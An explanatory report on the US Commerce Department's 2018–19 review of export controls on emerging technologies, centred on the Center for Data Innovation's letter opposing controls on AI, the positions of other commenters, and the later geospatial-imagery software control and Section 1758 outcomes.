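# The Center for Data Innovation's opposition to AI export controls in the 2018–19 Commerce Department review of emerging technologies

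## What did the Commerce Department ask about AI in 2018?

Export controls are rules that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these rules for items with both civilian and military uses. On 19 November 2018, BIS asked the public which "emerging technologies" the rules should cover, and listed artificial intelligence (AI) as one of fourteen fields. The Center for Data Innovation (the Center), a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), replied with a two-page letter urging BIS to leave out AI and machine learning altogether. BIS had asked a much narrower question than whether to control AI, and that affects how well the letter answers BIS's request.

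### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications, through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it (BIS, 2020).

Exporters can look up how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies an item in the Commerce Control List, which catalogues items under specific controls. The bureau's *Commerce Control List* page describes ten categories, including electronics (3) and computers (4), each with five product groups, including software (D) and technology (E). Every entry has a five-character export control classification number (ECCN). For example, 0A979 covers police helmets and shields, according to the International Trade Administration's *Export Control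 Classification # (ECCN) and (EAR99)*. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so a chip is a commodity and the process for making it is technology.

Items that fall under the EAR but are not on the list are classed as EAR99, which covers most products. An EAR99 item usually ships without a licence unless it is going to an embargoed country, a barred recipient or a prohibited use. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, puts listed items at 13.7 per cent of US exports by value in 2019, and exports that needed a licence at 0.4 per cent. BIS refused about 1 per cent of the applications it reviewed for tangible items that year. That refusal rate probably understates the effect of the rules, since exporters who expect a refusal tend not to apply.

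Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the EAR do not cover "published" software and technology, which anyone can obtain without restriction; posting them on a public website is enough. They also exclude the results of fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share, and on which the researchers have accepted no secrecy for commercial or security reasons. Once a company decides to keep a result to itself, that result becomes subject to the EAR again. In 2018, BIS could therefore control the unpublished source code of a commercial AI product, but not a paper on neural networks posted on a public website.

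The EAR also treat some releases within the United States as exports. When a company there shows technology or source code to a foreign national, the release is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The company needs a licence if it would need one to send the same material to that country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). Releases to green-card holders are exempt, and so is object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The rule mostly affects employers, but it can also apply to foreign students who join research under publication restrictions. In 2019 about 4 per cent of licence applications were for deemed exports, and about 44 per cent of those applications concerned Chinese nationals, Fergusson and colleagues report.

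Most entries on the Commerce Control List follow agreements with other governments. The main agreement for dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member states keep common control lists but cannot block one another's exports. BIS can also impose controls that other governments haven't agreed to. A foreign buyer may then get the same item at home or from a third country, a problem export lawyers call foreign availability. Since 1969, Congress has directed the government to consider foreign availability, because the American firm loses the sale and the buyer still gets the item.

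### What Congress required in Section 1758

The Export Control Reform Act became law on 13 August 2018. It gave the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) a permanent legal basis, which they had lacked for most of two decades. Section 1758 required the administration to identify emerging and foundational technologies that the export control lists had missed.

That section grew out of an argument about foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body, reviews foreign stakes in American companies for security risks. In late 2017, the sponsors of a bill to reform CFIUS wanted it to review outbound deals as well, such as overseas joint ventures, through which American companies might hand over sensitive technology that no export rule covered. The law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) recounts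 the objections that the proposal would have caught many harmless ventures and missed the same technology when it left in an ordinary sale. Congress settled on export controls, which apply to a technology whatever the form of the deal. Legislators had AI in mind from the start. In April 2018, Edward Royce, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, named it alongside advanced semiconductors when he described the gaps the bill would close.

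Section 1758, in the text that FindLaw publishes, requires a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". In doing so they must take into account:

- the development of the technologies in foreign countries;
- the effect that controls may have on their development in the United States;
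- how effective controls would be in limiting their spread abroad.

Congress required agencies to weigh these factors but set no threshold for any of them, so a technology that foreign laboratories are already developing can still be controlled. Akin Gump nonetheless saw a high bar for controls that the United States imposes alone, citing the Act's statement that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective". The firm advised commenters to submit evidence, such as a foreign supplier's name, brochures and specifications, and warned that merely asserting that a technology was available everywhere would not help officials.

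The process must also include a period for public notice and comment. Commerce then has wide discretion over how strict a control should be, but it must at least require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China is under an arms embargo, so any AI technology that the agencies identified would need a licence for export there, whatever Commerce decided about other countries. Under the Act, Commerce need not require a licence in some cases, such as when a company sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers, along with the associated technology. The State Department must propose each new control to the relevant multilateral group. If the group has not adopted it within three years, officials may decide whether to continue the control unilaterally.

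BIS already had most of this power. It could control a novel item at short notice by placing it in a temporary class, the 0Y521 series. Congress had now required BIS to do what had been optional, and to report to congressional committees every 180 days.

### What the notice contained

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the first public step in carrying out that duty with its notice of 19 November, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). It was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comment that an agency makes before it drafts any rule. Some accounts, including Fergusson and colleagues', drop the word "advance", which wrongly implies that a draft rule existed. BIS planned to read the comments, work out with other agencies which technologies to list, and then publish a proposed rule for further public comment.

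AI and machine learning came second among the fourteen categories. The others were biotechnology, quantum information, hypersonics, robotics, 3D printing, advanced materials, microprocessors, advanced computing, data analytics, logistics, brain-computer interfaces, surveillance, and positioning and timing. Under AI, BIS gave an odd mix of eleven examples. Four are methods: neural networks and deep learning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), genetic and similar algorithms, and expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists and were decades old by 2018. Another four are tasks: computer vision, speech processing, natural language processing (such as machine translation), and planning (such as scheduling and game playing). The remaining three are the manipulation of audio and video (voice cloning and deepfakes), "AI cloud technologies" and "AI chipsets".

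BIS described the fourteen categories as a representative list within which it wanted to find out "whether there are specific emerging technologies" that mattered to national security. It did not present them as a list of things to control, which would have taken in nearly the whole field of AI, down to scheduling software. It added that effective controls had to be possible and had to avoid harming American leadership in science and engineering. In *Initiative to Designate "Emerging and Foundational Technologies"* (2018), the law firm Orrick thought it unlikely that the government would designate all AI technology, but expected officials to take a broad view because it is hard to pick out the sensitive parts of what industry produces.

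BIS put seven questions to the public. In plain words, they were:

1. How should BIS define an emerging technology, so that it can recognise one in future?
2. By what criteria should it pick out the technologies within each category that matter to security?
3. Where should it look for them?
4. Which other fields deserve a review?
5. How far has development got, in the United States and elsewhere?
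6. What would controls on specific emerging technologies do to American technological leadership?
7. Is there a better approach, for example one based on how mature a technology is?

Questions 5 and 6 correspond to two of the factors in Section 1758. BIS asked no separate question about the remaining factor, whether a control would limit the spread of a technology, although it listed that factor in the background to the notice. BIS was also inconsistent about the legal standard. The Act's standard is that a technology be "essential" to national security, but the notice uses "essential" in some places and the weaker "important" in others, including the question about criteria.

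BIS did not seek to extend its authority to anything outside the EAR, such as fundamental research. It left existing entries on the Commerce Control List unchanged and deferred foundational technologies to a separate notice. It was less clear whether the notice covered software. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* (2018), which the firm sent to clients on the day of publication, interpreted the notice as covering only technology in the special sense of know-how, not physical goods or software. Orrick told its clients to expect controls on equipment and software too. Akin Gump's reading follows the wording of the Act more closely, but it is hard to reconcile with a list that includes chipsets.

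Akin Gump also pointed out that BIS had not defined any of the terms on the list or explained the security concern behind each one. Someone who worked on machine translation, for example, had to guess what BIS meant by the term and why the technology might be dangerous. Commenters therefore had some reason to fear broad controls, even though BIS had asked a narrow question.

### What a listing would have meant for a company

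If BIS had moved a machine-learning technique from EAR99 to the Commerce Control List, an American firm would have needed a licence to send its unpublished know-how on that technique to a customer in China. Under the deemed-export rule, it would also have needed one to share that know-how with a Chinese engineer on a work visa in its own California office. Wilful violations of the EAR carry up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

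A listing would also have affected the firm's investors. Before 10 November 2018, CFIUS could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of an American business. On that date, nine days before the notice appeared, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Determination and Temporary Provisions Pertaining to a Pilot Program* (2018) took effect. It classed any technology controlled under Section 1758 as a "critical technology" and required the parties to certain foreign investments in companies that make or develop such technology to notify CFIUS, usually at least 45 days before closing. Small stakes counted if they came with access to non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in decisions about the technology. One of Treasury's examples is a 4 per cent holding with the right to observe board meetings. The penalty for not filing could be as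 much as the value of the deal, and investors from friendly countries were not exempt.

The scheme covered a company only if it used its critical technology in connection with its business in one of 27 listed industries, or had designed the technology specifically for one of them. The list includes semiconductors, computers, aircraft and telephone equipment, but not software publishing. The scheme probably would not have covered a start-up selling translation software to banks, but it would have covered one designing AI for chip factories.

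Akin Gump called the exercise the "most complex, intellectually challenging and economically significant effort" of its kind, though the firm sells advice on export rules and has some interest in describing it that way. It also objected to the timetable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted comments by 19 December, thirty days after publication and in the middle of the holiday season, but had previously allowed sixty days on matters as narrow as spraying and fogging systems. On 14 December, BIS issued a second notice under the same title, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), which cited requests for more time and moved the deadline to 10 January 2019. The Center's letter is dated 6 December, before the extension.

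## What did the Center for Data Innovation argue, and did other commenters agree?

The Center for Data Innovation (2018) argued that BIS should exempt AI because controls would cost American companies the sales that pay for their research, and because the technologies BIS had listed were too old to count as emerging. Other commenters often shared these worries, but many of them asked for narrow controls instead of an exemption.

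### The Center's two arguments

The Center, a non-profit with staff in Washington and Brussels, promotes data-driven innovation in business and government. Daniel Castro, its founder and director, signed the letter with Joshua New, then a senior policy analyst there. Castro is now also president of ITIF, according to the Center's web page for the letter, *Comments to the Department of Commerce on Export Controls for Emerging Technologies*.

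The Center first argued that although AI is dual-use, the "vast majority" of its uses will be civilian, so controls could shut American companies out of a good deal of ordinary business. It predicted that firms from other countries would probably serve those customers instead. American firms would then earn less and have less to spend on research, at a time when other countries, some of them adversaries, were trying to overtake the early American lead in AI.

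Having civilian uses does not set AI apart from other dual-use items, since they all do. A large civilian market makes a control more expensive but does not affect how dangerous the military uses are.

The loss of sales is plausible, but the Center did not estimate its size or name any foreign company that would take the business. Akin Gump had advised commenters to send that kind of evidence. ITIF (2019) published estimates of lost exports in May 2019, four months after the comment period closed. The Center also wrote about sales of "AI-enabled products and services", although Commerce could exempt many finished products. Controls on unpublished know-how would have been costly too, for example to firms with overseas laboratories or foreign engineers, but the Center did not discuss this.

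If foreign firms can replace American ones, the control also does little for security. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wrote in its comment that unilateral controls on products available worldwide "would not enhance national security". The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Comments on Emerging Technologies ANPRM* (2019) made the same point about know-how that foreign rivals already have. The Center argued only that American firms would lose, and never weighed how a control might affect security.

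Second, the Center argued that neural networks, computer vision, expert systems, natural language processing, data analytics and context-aware computing (software that adapts to its user's situation) were not "emerging" because they were all in wide use. Companies had deployed expert systems since at least the 1980s. Natural language processing went back to the 1950s, and a footnote cites a history of the first public demonstration of machine translation, by Georgetown University and IBM in January 1954. The Center acknowledged that these fields were still advancing but held that steady progress did not make them emerging technologies.

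This is a fair criticism of the BIS list, where expert systems looked out of place. It is a weaker reason for excluding all of AI, because an old field can contain new methods, and BIS had asked which specific technologies within each category mattered. The Center gave dates for only two of the eleven AI examples and did not mention deepfakes or AI chips, both of which BIS had listed.

Even if BIS had agreed that AI was too old to count as emerging, it could still have considered mature AI techniques for control as "foundational" technologies. Section 1758 covers those too, although BIS had left them for a later notice, and the Semiconductor Industry Association noted that the Act judges them by the same standards. The association also turned the age argument into a usable rule by proposing that a technology count as emerging only while it is still in development, and that know-how for making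 or using items already in production be left out. Under that rule, a translation method in products already on sale would not be controlled as emerging, but a new one in a company's laboratory might be.

Other commenters made this argument too. Amazon told BIS that AI and four other categories were "ubiquitous" products of decades of work, according to *Defining "Emerging Technologies"*, a survey of the docket by Lichtenbaum, Ban and Johnson, lawyers at Covington & Burling. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comments on the Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) cited the Center for Data Innovation's letter for the history of expert systems and language processing, and added that 3D printing was an emerging technology in the 1980s and that the first commercial robot went on sale in 1956.

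### ITIF's separate comment

ITIF filed its own comment on 13 December, a week after the Center. It began with the security question that the Center had skipped, telling BIS to consider how much military or intelligence advantage a technology could give an adversary. It also told BIS to consider what is being transferred (a final product, an intermediate product, a process or intellectual property) and whether the target country could get the same thing at home or from someone else. Unlike the Center's letter, these distinctions would give BIS a way to treat a finished translation program differently from the unpublished method behind it.

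ITIF then argued that controls had become more expensive. For much of the post-war period, few other countries could supply buyers that the United States refused, and American companies were far enough ahead to absorb the lost sales. By 2018, the United States faced potential equals in technology for the first time since the Second World War, and one of them, China, was also an adversary. In AI, ITIF thought China was "poised to catch up and perhaps surpass" American firms.

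ITIF offered this as a reason for caution, but it can also support the opposite view, because a government would most want to withhold an advantage from a military rival that has nearly caught up. Which view is stronger depends largely on what China still needed from abroad, and that differed between software, chips and chipmaking machines.

### CSET's comment, layer by layer

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, went through those layers one at a time in a comment that its director, Jason Matheny, sent on 10 January 2019.

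On software, Matheny (2019) largely agreed with the Center for Data Innovation. Industry pays for much of American AI research out of its profits, so a control that cut exports would cut research. Matheny also raised problems that the Center had not. More than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants, and limits on what they could work on would push some to leave and deter others from coming. Many AI researchers were also strongly committed to sharing their results and code, and controls would damage the government's already fragile relations with them.

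Unlike the Center, Matheny also argued that the controls would fail at their purpose, because software is easy to steal or pass on illicitly and "AI" is hard to define in law. An official would have to specify which principles, algorithms, model architectures, datasets and parameter weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) count as AI. Careful researchers would respond to a vague rule by sharing too little, while unscrupulous ones would exploit it.

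Even so, Matheny did not ask BIS to exempt all AI software. In the comment, Matheny accepted controls, some of which BIS already had, on products designed for police and intelligence services, as well as controls on biometric technology that governments can use for mass surveillance. Matheny also accepted controls on components of automated censorship tools when the concern was who was buying them, and thought such rules might improve the government's standing with AI researchers.

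The comment advised against controls on AI chips for now. It argued that most exported chips would go to harmless uses, and that foreign dependence on American suppliers gave the United States influence it might want later. If Washington cut off the supply, other countries would invest in making their own chips. It also said that controls on chip designs would not work, because designs are easy to steal and many people have the skills to produce them.

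Matheny recommended controls on chipmaking equipment. American firms produced 47 per cent of the world's supply of this equipment, Japanese firms 30 per cent and Dutch firms over 17 per cent. The newest lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, cost $120 million each, and equipping one factory typically cost more than $10 billion. These machines were too large and fragile to smuggle easily, and few companies knew how to build them. Matheny wrote that existing controls on the equipment had not led buyers to develop substitutes.

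Such a control also depends on allies, since more than half of the equipment came from outside the United States. The Business Roundtable cited an earlier case in which allies did not cooperate. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found American rules on exporting semiconductor technology to China "unclear and inconsistent". Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement did not enforce similar controls, so China kept getting the equipment and American manufacturers lost market share to Japanese ones.

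### Did export controls create China's fastest supercomputer?

Matheny argued that chip controls lead buyers to make their own chips, citing the example of the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine that became the fastest computer in the world in June 2016. According to Matheny, American controls stopped Intel from supplying Xeon processors for the machine in 2016, and China replaced them with a processor of its own. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Chinese chip industry gained as much, along with valuable experience.

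The example has the wrong computer and year. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips to the Chinese company Inspur for certain supercomputer projects, and then refused the licence, Intel told The Register (2015). *International HPC Activities*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Jack Dongarra, dates the wider block to February 2015 and names four Chinese institutions, which do not include the Wuxi centre that houses TaihuLight. The block probably did not affect TaihuLight's schedule, because its builders already planned to use Chinese processors, according to *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (Feldman, 2016).

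Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, then the world's fastest computer, was the machine that lost its Intel chips. Its builders at the National University of Defense Technology had to replace its Xeon Phi accelerators, the chips that do much of the arithmetic. They took about two years to design and install a Chinese substitute, the Matrix-2000, which Dongarra called "an impressive result" (quoted in HPCwire, 2017). The new chip performed about 2.5 trillion calculations a second. Dongarra judged that roughly equal to Intel's latest Xeon Phi, although the 2016 slides list the Intel chip at up to 3.5 trillion.

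This case supports Matheny's general prediction. Dongarra summed up the Chinese response to the block as "anything but from the US", and Feldman thought the block had led to a more concerted effort to make such chips in China.

But the control also delayed China. Without it, Feldman wrote, Tianhe-2 would probably have had an Intel upgrade well before TaihuLight came online in 2016. Tianhe-2's builders had hoped to install their own chip that year, but the upgrade was only a quarter complete in September 2017. The upgraded machine also kept its 35,584 older Intel main processors, so the builders replaced only some of its Intel chips. Whether the two-year delay was worthwhile depends on what the blocked centres would have done with the faster machine. The Commerce Department had cited concerns about nuclear research.

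Intel's loss looks modest too. Its data-centre business brought in $14.4 billion the year before, according to Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales*, so a loss in the hundreds of millions would come to a few per cent. Such losses are some evidence for the Center's argument that lost sales lead to lost research, but they involve a few large state customers for chips, which the Center did not discuss. A control on a whole field of commercial software could cost far more or far less.

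### Who else wanted AI left alone?

The Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for human rights online, came closest to the Center's position. It wanted the digital technologies on the BIS list to "remain unencumbered", and compared controls on openly available AI to controls on electricity. It also had experience with an earlier attempt to control software. A few years before, governments had agreed to control network intrusion tools, but security researchers found that the rules covered software they used for defence, and negotiating exemptions took three years. That history is better evidence against a broad AI control than the age of expert systems, because it shows what happened when officials tried to write a similar rule.

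Developers all over the world built AI on American platforms such as TensorFlow, Google's software library, and Amazon's cloud services. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that these platforms spread American attitudes to privacy and government surveillance, and that controls that weakened the platforms would leave more room for China's (Watney, 2019, *Comments of the R Street Institute*). The argument is weaker for TensorFlow, which is open source, because the EAR do not cover published software. It applies better to cloud services and to the hiring of foreign staff. The institute warned that small firms would suffer most, but accepted that BIS might find some controls necessary and asked that they be "narrowly tailored".

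### Requests for narrow controls

That phrase, or something close to it, recurs across the docket, which held more than 230 public comments by the time of the Covington survey. Lichtenbaum and colleagues report that Microsoft suggested controls aimed at particular uses and users, and Google sought an exemption from the deemed-export rule. The Internet Association, which represented Google, Amazon, Facebook and other internet companies, objected to "overly broad or unclear" controls in its *Comments on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019). Baksh (2019) reported in *Industry group says imposing broad export controls on emerging tech will hurt* that the Cybersecurity Coalition, a trade group of security firms, also warned of harm from controls on a "broad swath" of computing technologies.

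The Semiconductor Industry Association set the most demanding conditions for new controls. It supported the review provided that BIS followed the Act, which it thought required BIS to name the military or intelligence use that worried it, show that the technology was exclusive to the United States, and wait until other governments had agreed to the same control. Few technologies would meet all three conditions. The association had an interest in that outcome, since its members needed foreign sales to fund research that took up 18 per cent of their revenue on average. But it conceded that a technology unique to the United States would be a "worthy candidate" for control, and it named foreign competitors in microprocessors, including HiSilicon in China and Fujitsu in Japan. It also reported that some customers were already designing their products without American chips because they feared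 losing the supply.

Sam Weiss Evans, a researcher who had studied dual-use controls for more than a decade, reached a similar position because up to four years can pass between the United States identifying a technology and its partners controlling it too. In *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, Evans (2019) recommended formal controls only for the narrowest band of technology, which the United States could be sure only it would have for that long. For everything else, Evans wanted officials to develop other ways of handling the risk, and not to treat a technology as harmless because export controls suited it badly.

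The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made the strongest case for new controls. CSIS senior vice president James Lewis wrote in *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that the existing system did not adequately protect emerging technologies. Officials had designed it for the Cold War, when they asked how advanced a technology was, how close the Soviet Union had come to it, and whether it was available elsewhere. Lewis thought they should now ask whether the United States wanted China to have a technology, and whether trying to prevent that would do American capabilities more harm than good.

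Lewis agreed with the critics that technical thresholds for AI would be hard to write and would soon go out of date, so he concluded that BIS should base controls on the buyer. A "catch-all" rule would require approval for transfers of any technology to listed users connected with the Chinese military and security services, and leave most civilian trade alone. Such a rule depends on knowing who is behind a Chinese company, which Lewis admitted was difficult to establish.

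Under this plan, much of what the Center wanted to protect would have remained free of export controls. CSIS would have exempted fundamental research and open-source technology, and it saw no unacceptable risk in selling graphics processors to Chinese makers of smart cars. It wanted scrutiny of joint ventures and of transfers of production equipment, intellectual property and unpublished know-how. The Center asked BIS to apply no export controls to AI. Taken literally, that would have ruled out even controls limited to military buyers, and the Center gave no reason for going that far.

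## What came of the review?

The 2018 notice never led to a general rule on AI. BIS controlled one narrow kind of AI software in January 2020, and that control lapsed three years later. Otherwise, BIS used Section 1758 mostly for chemicals, biological equipment and electronics.

### The control on geospatial software

On 6 January 2020, BIS began requiring a licence to export certain software that trains neural networks on geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs. *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) placed this software in the 0Y521 series, the temporary class for novel items, under the software entry 0D521. The Commerce Department can use that class only if the Defense and State Departments agree that an item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies a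 control.

Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) points out that BIS did not explain what security problem it had in mind. James Lewis of CSIS said in Reuters' *U.S. Government Limits Exports of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2020) that drones and satellites could use the software to identify targets automatically, and that officials did not want American companies helping China make AI products for its military.

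The entry applies only to software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type often used to recognise images, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds. A point cloud is a set of measured points in space, such as a laser scanner produces. The software must also have all four of these features:

1. It has a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as examples of what the network should and should not look for.
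2. It makes the positive examples more alike by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network on both sets of examples to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in geospatial imagery, by matching rotational patterns.

Suppose an American company sells a program that lets an analyst label objects in satellite images and laser scans as trucks or not trucks. The program turns the trucks to face the same way, evens out their size and colour, trains a network on the examples and then searches new images for matching patterns. The program has all four features, so the company would have needed a licence to sell it in Britain or Japan as well as in China.

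If the company trains the network itself and sells only the finished truck detector, 0D521 does not cover it. The buyer cannot choose examples or train anything, so the detector lacks the first three features. It might be just as useful to an army that only wanted to find trucks.

The licence requirement applied to every country except Canada. Officials judged each application on its merits, and the only licence exception was for US government agencies. The control did not cover hardware or the know-how behind the software, but the deemed-export rule applied to source code. Akin Gump warned that a company would need a licence to show the code to a foreign employee on a work visa, even if that employee had written it.

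SPIE, a professional society for optics, told BIS that even this narrow entry left several key terms undefined, including "geospatial imagery" and "rotational pattern". SPIE's *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* gives the example of carmakers' software that builds road maps from data collected by cars. SPIE thought BIS probably meant to control only the analysis of aerial images, but a broad reading could cover this software too.

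SPIE also reported evidence that countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement might already have better software than BIS had described. The Internet Association (2020) told BIS that the rule covered widely available machine learning with no connection to national security and would help foreign developers overtake American ones. The Center had made much the same prediction about controls on AI as a whole.

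### Why the control ended

A 0Y521 control lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, provided the United States has proposed the same control to the relevant multilateral group. Any extension beyond three years requires the Under Secretary for Industry and Security to decide that it serves national security or foreign policy, and BIS must publish that decision. These limits are meant to keep unilateral controls from lasting for years by default.

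The United States sent its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement during the control's first year, but the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic. BIS therefore extended the control in January 2021 through *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). The pandemic also limited the group's discussions in 2021, so BIS extended the control again through *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). Under the second extension, the software would be classified as EAR99 on 6 January 2023 unless BIS renewed the control or moved the software to another entry.

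BIS did neither. According to its *Emerging Technology Division* page, the United States "did not obtain consensus" at Wassenaar and the control expired in January 2023.

In June 2026, the table of 0Y521 items, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still listed the geospatial software, but it gave the same end date of 6 January 2023 and recorded no amendment after January 2022. The table also still listed an epoxy whose control had an end date in November 2016, so BIS evidently does not always remove expired entries.

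For three years, American firms needed licences for software that the other Wassenaar members had not agreed to control. The Center had warned about this situation, but without figures for refused licences or lost sales, it is impossible to tell whether foreign competitors gained from it.

### Was this control a result of the review?

Lawyers disagreed about this as soon as the rule appeared. Akin Gump told clients that BIS was still studying AI under Section 1758 and that the new rule "is not such a control". The firm suspected that BIS had chosen the older 0Y521 procedure because it allowed the agency to act at once, whereas Section 1758 required public comment first. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) also found no apparent direct tie between the rule and the work on emerging technologies.

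White & Case, another law firm, took the opposite view. Its *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues First "Emerging Technology" Control* treats the rule as a follow-up to the 2018 notice and warns that foreign investors in companies making the software might have to notify CFIUS. Reuters likewise called the rule the first measure Commerce had completed under the 2018 law.

BIS later agreed with White & Case about the legal label. Its October 2021 press release, *Commerce Identifies Emerging Technology, Expands controls On Exports Of Software*, reported that 37 technologies were already controlled under Section 1758, all but one of them through multilateral groups. The exception must be the geospatial software, because BIS's list has no other unilateral control. When BIS extended the control in January 2022, it called the software an emerging technology and described the control as "consistent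 with Section 1758".

BIS has not said how it chose this software, so it is unclear whether the control came out of the public review. The 2020 rule cites the Export Control Reform Act as BIS's general authority, but does not mention Section 1758, the 2018 notice or any of the comments on it. Akin Gump explained that officials usually find candidates for 0Y521 when a company asks the government to classify a product and no existing entry fits. The control's four detailed features are consistent with that kind of origin.

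By BIS's later account, this is therefore a Section 1758 control, but there is little evidence that the 2018 notice or the comments on it led to the control.

### What BIS controlled under Section 1758

By December 2026, BIS's list contained 47 controls. All except the control on geospatial software followed agreements in the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate controls on items that could help make chemical or biological weapons.

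| Date of BIS rule | Agreed through | Number | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Wassenaar | 5 | Microwave transistors, software that restores chips after an electromagnetic pulse, post-quantum cryptography, underwater sound receivers, aircraft that launch space rockets |
| January 2020 | None | 1 | Geospatial training software |
| June 2020 | Australia Group | 25 | 24 precursor chemicals and single-use chambers for growing biological cultures |
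| October 2020 | Wassenaar | 6 | Items including software for making chip patterns, police monitoring software and sub-orbital craft |
| October 2021 | Australia Group | 1 | Gene-synthesis software |
| August 2022 | Wassenaar | 4 | Chip-design software, two semiconductor materials and a combustion technology |
| January 2023 | Australia Group | 4 | Marine toxins |
| December 2024 | Australia Group | 1 | Automated peptide synthesisers |

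Several of these controls concern chips, but none covers neural networks, language processing or machine learning in general. The list does not include the controls on AI chips that began in 2022 or the later control on model weights.

The public comments can have had little influence on the first five controls. BIS collected comments until 10 January 2019, but Wassenaar members had already agreed to these controls in December 2018, as BIS noted in *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies Agreed at Wassenaar Arrangement* (2019).

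The proposed control on gene-synthesis software went through the full Section 1758 process. In November 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to control software that operates certain DNA-making machines and can design working genetic elements from digital data. It feared that someone could use the software to make pathogens or toxins without first obtaining controlled genetic material. This time BIS cited the 2018 notice and said it had received 36 comments on biotechnology, none of which specifically addressed this software.

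Four respondents then commented on the proposal itself. One argued that "technology" in Section 1758 means only know-how, as Akin Gump had thought in 2018. In the final rule, published on 5 October (Federal Register 2021), BIS rejected that reading and said the section also covers software and physical goods. By then the Australia Group had adopted the same control, so it would not apply only to American firms.

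### Delay and a change of terms

BIS did not turn to foundational technologies, the other half of its task under Section 1758, until 27 August 2020. In *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020), it asked the public how to define them and which lightly controlled items might deserve stricter controls. It gave semiconductor manufacturing equipment, lasers, sensors and underwater systems as examples, because they could help China, Russia or Venezuela develop their own military technology. BIS expected the review to lead to new rules and further comment periods.

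In June 2021, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published *Unfinished Business*, a staff report criticising the delay. In it, Rafaelof (2021) wrote that the Commerce Department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities" because it had not finished a list of either emerging or foundational technologies. BIS had received 246 responses to the 2018 notice and 54 to the 2020 one, but had not explained how it would use them. Rafaelof's views are not necessarily those of the commissioners.

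The main worry was that sensitive technology could leave the country or attract foreign investors while BIS was still deciding what to control. Rafaelof cited a CSET finding that American AI start-ups had raised just over $17 billion in foreign investment in 2019 and 2020. Some of those investors would probably have had to notify CFIUS if the relevant AI technologies had been clearly defined.

The criticism is fair about AI, since BIS had controlled only the geospatial software, but less fair about the review as a whole. Section 1758 calls for a continuing process to identify technologies, and by BIS's count 37 were already controlled when Rafaelof wrote.

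In May 2022, while proposing controls on four marine toxins, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would stop labeling technologies "emerging" or "foundational" and call both kinds "Section 1758 technologies". It said that choosing between the labels had sometimes delayed controls. The Act neither defined the two terms nor treated them differently.

The toxins illustrated the problem because they occur naturally, and so are hardly emerging, but new methods had made them easier to isolate and purify. BIS added that one company might already be using a technology that other manufacturers were still developing. This also complicates the Semiconductor Industry Association's proposal to treat a technology as emerging only while it is in development.

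The change removed much of the legal force of the Center's second argument, because after May 2022 a company could no longer expect to keep an AI technique off the control list by showing that the technique was decades old.

### Did the Center's letter influence the outcome?

On AI software, the Center got most of what it wanted from the review. BIS did not restrict the broad fields listed in the 2018 notice, and its one AI control covered a small group of programs for a limited time. Lewis told Reuters that industry would probably welcome the geospatial rule because companies had feared a much broader crackdown.

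No known document shows that the Center's letter caused this outcome. BIS had never proposed to control AI as a whole, so the lack of a general rule does not show that anyone persuaded it against one. Many other commenters had asked for narrow controls, which are closer to what BIS adopted in 2020 than the full exemption the Center sought.

BIS also had practical reasons to move slowly. It preferred controls that other governments would share, and it was short of specialists. Rafaelof reports that BIS's budget request for 2021 included five more posts for work on emerging and foundational technologies. When the geospatial rule appeared, Akin Gump advised that general arguments against controlling AI were unlikely to succeed, and that BIS was more likely to accept help making the wording precise.

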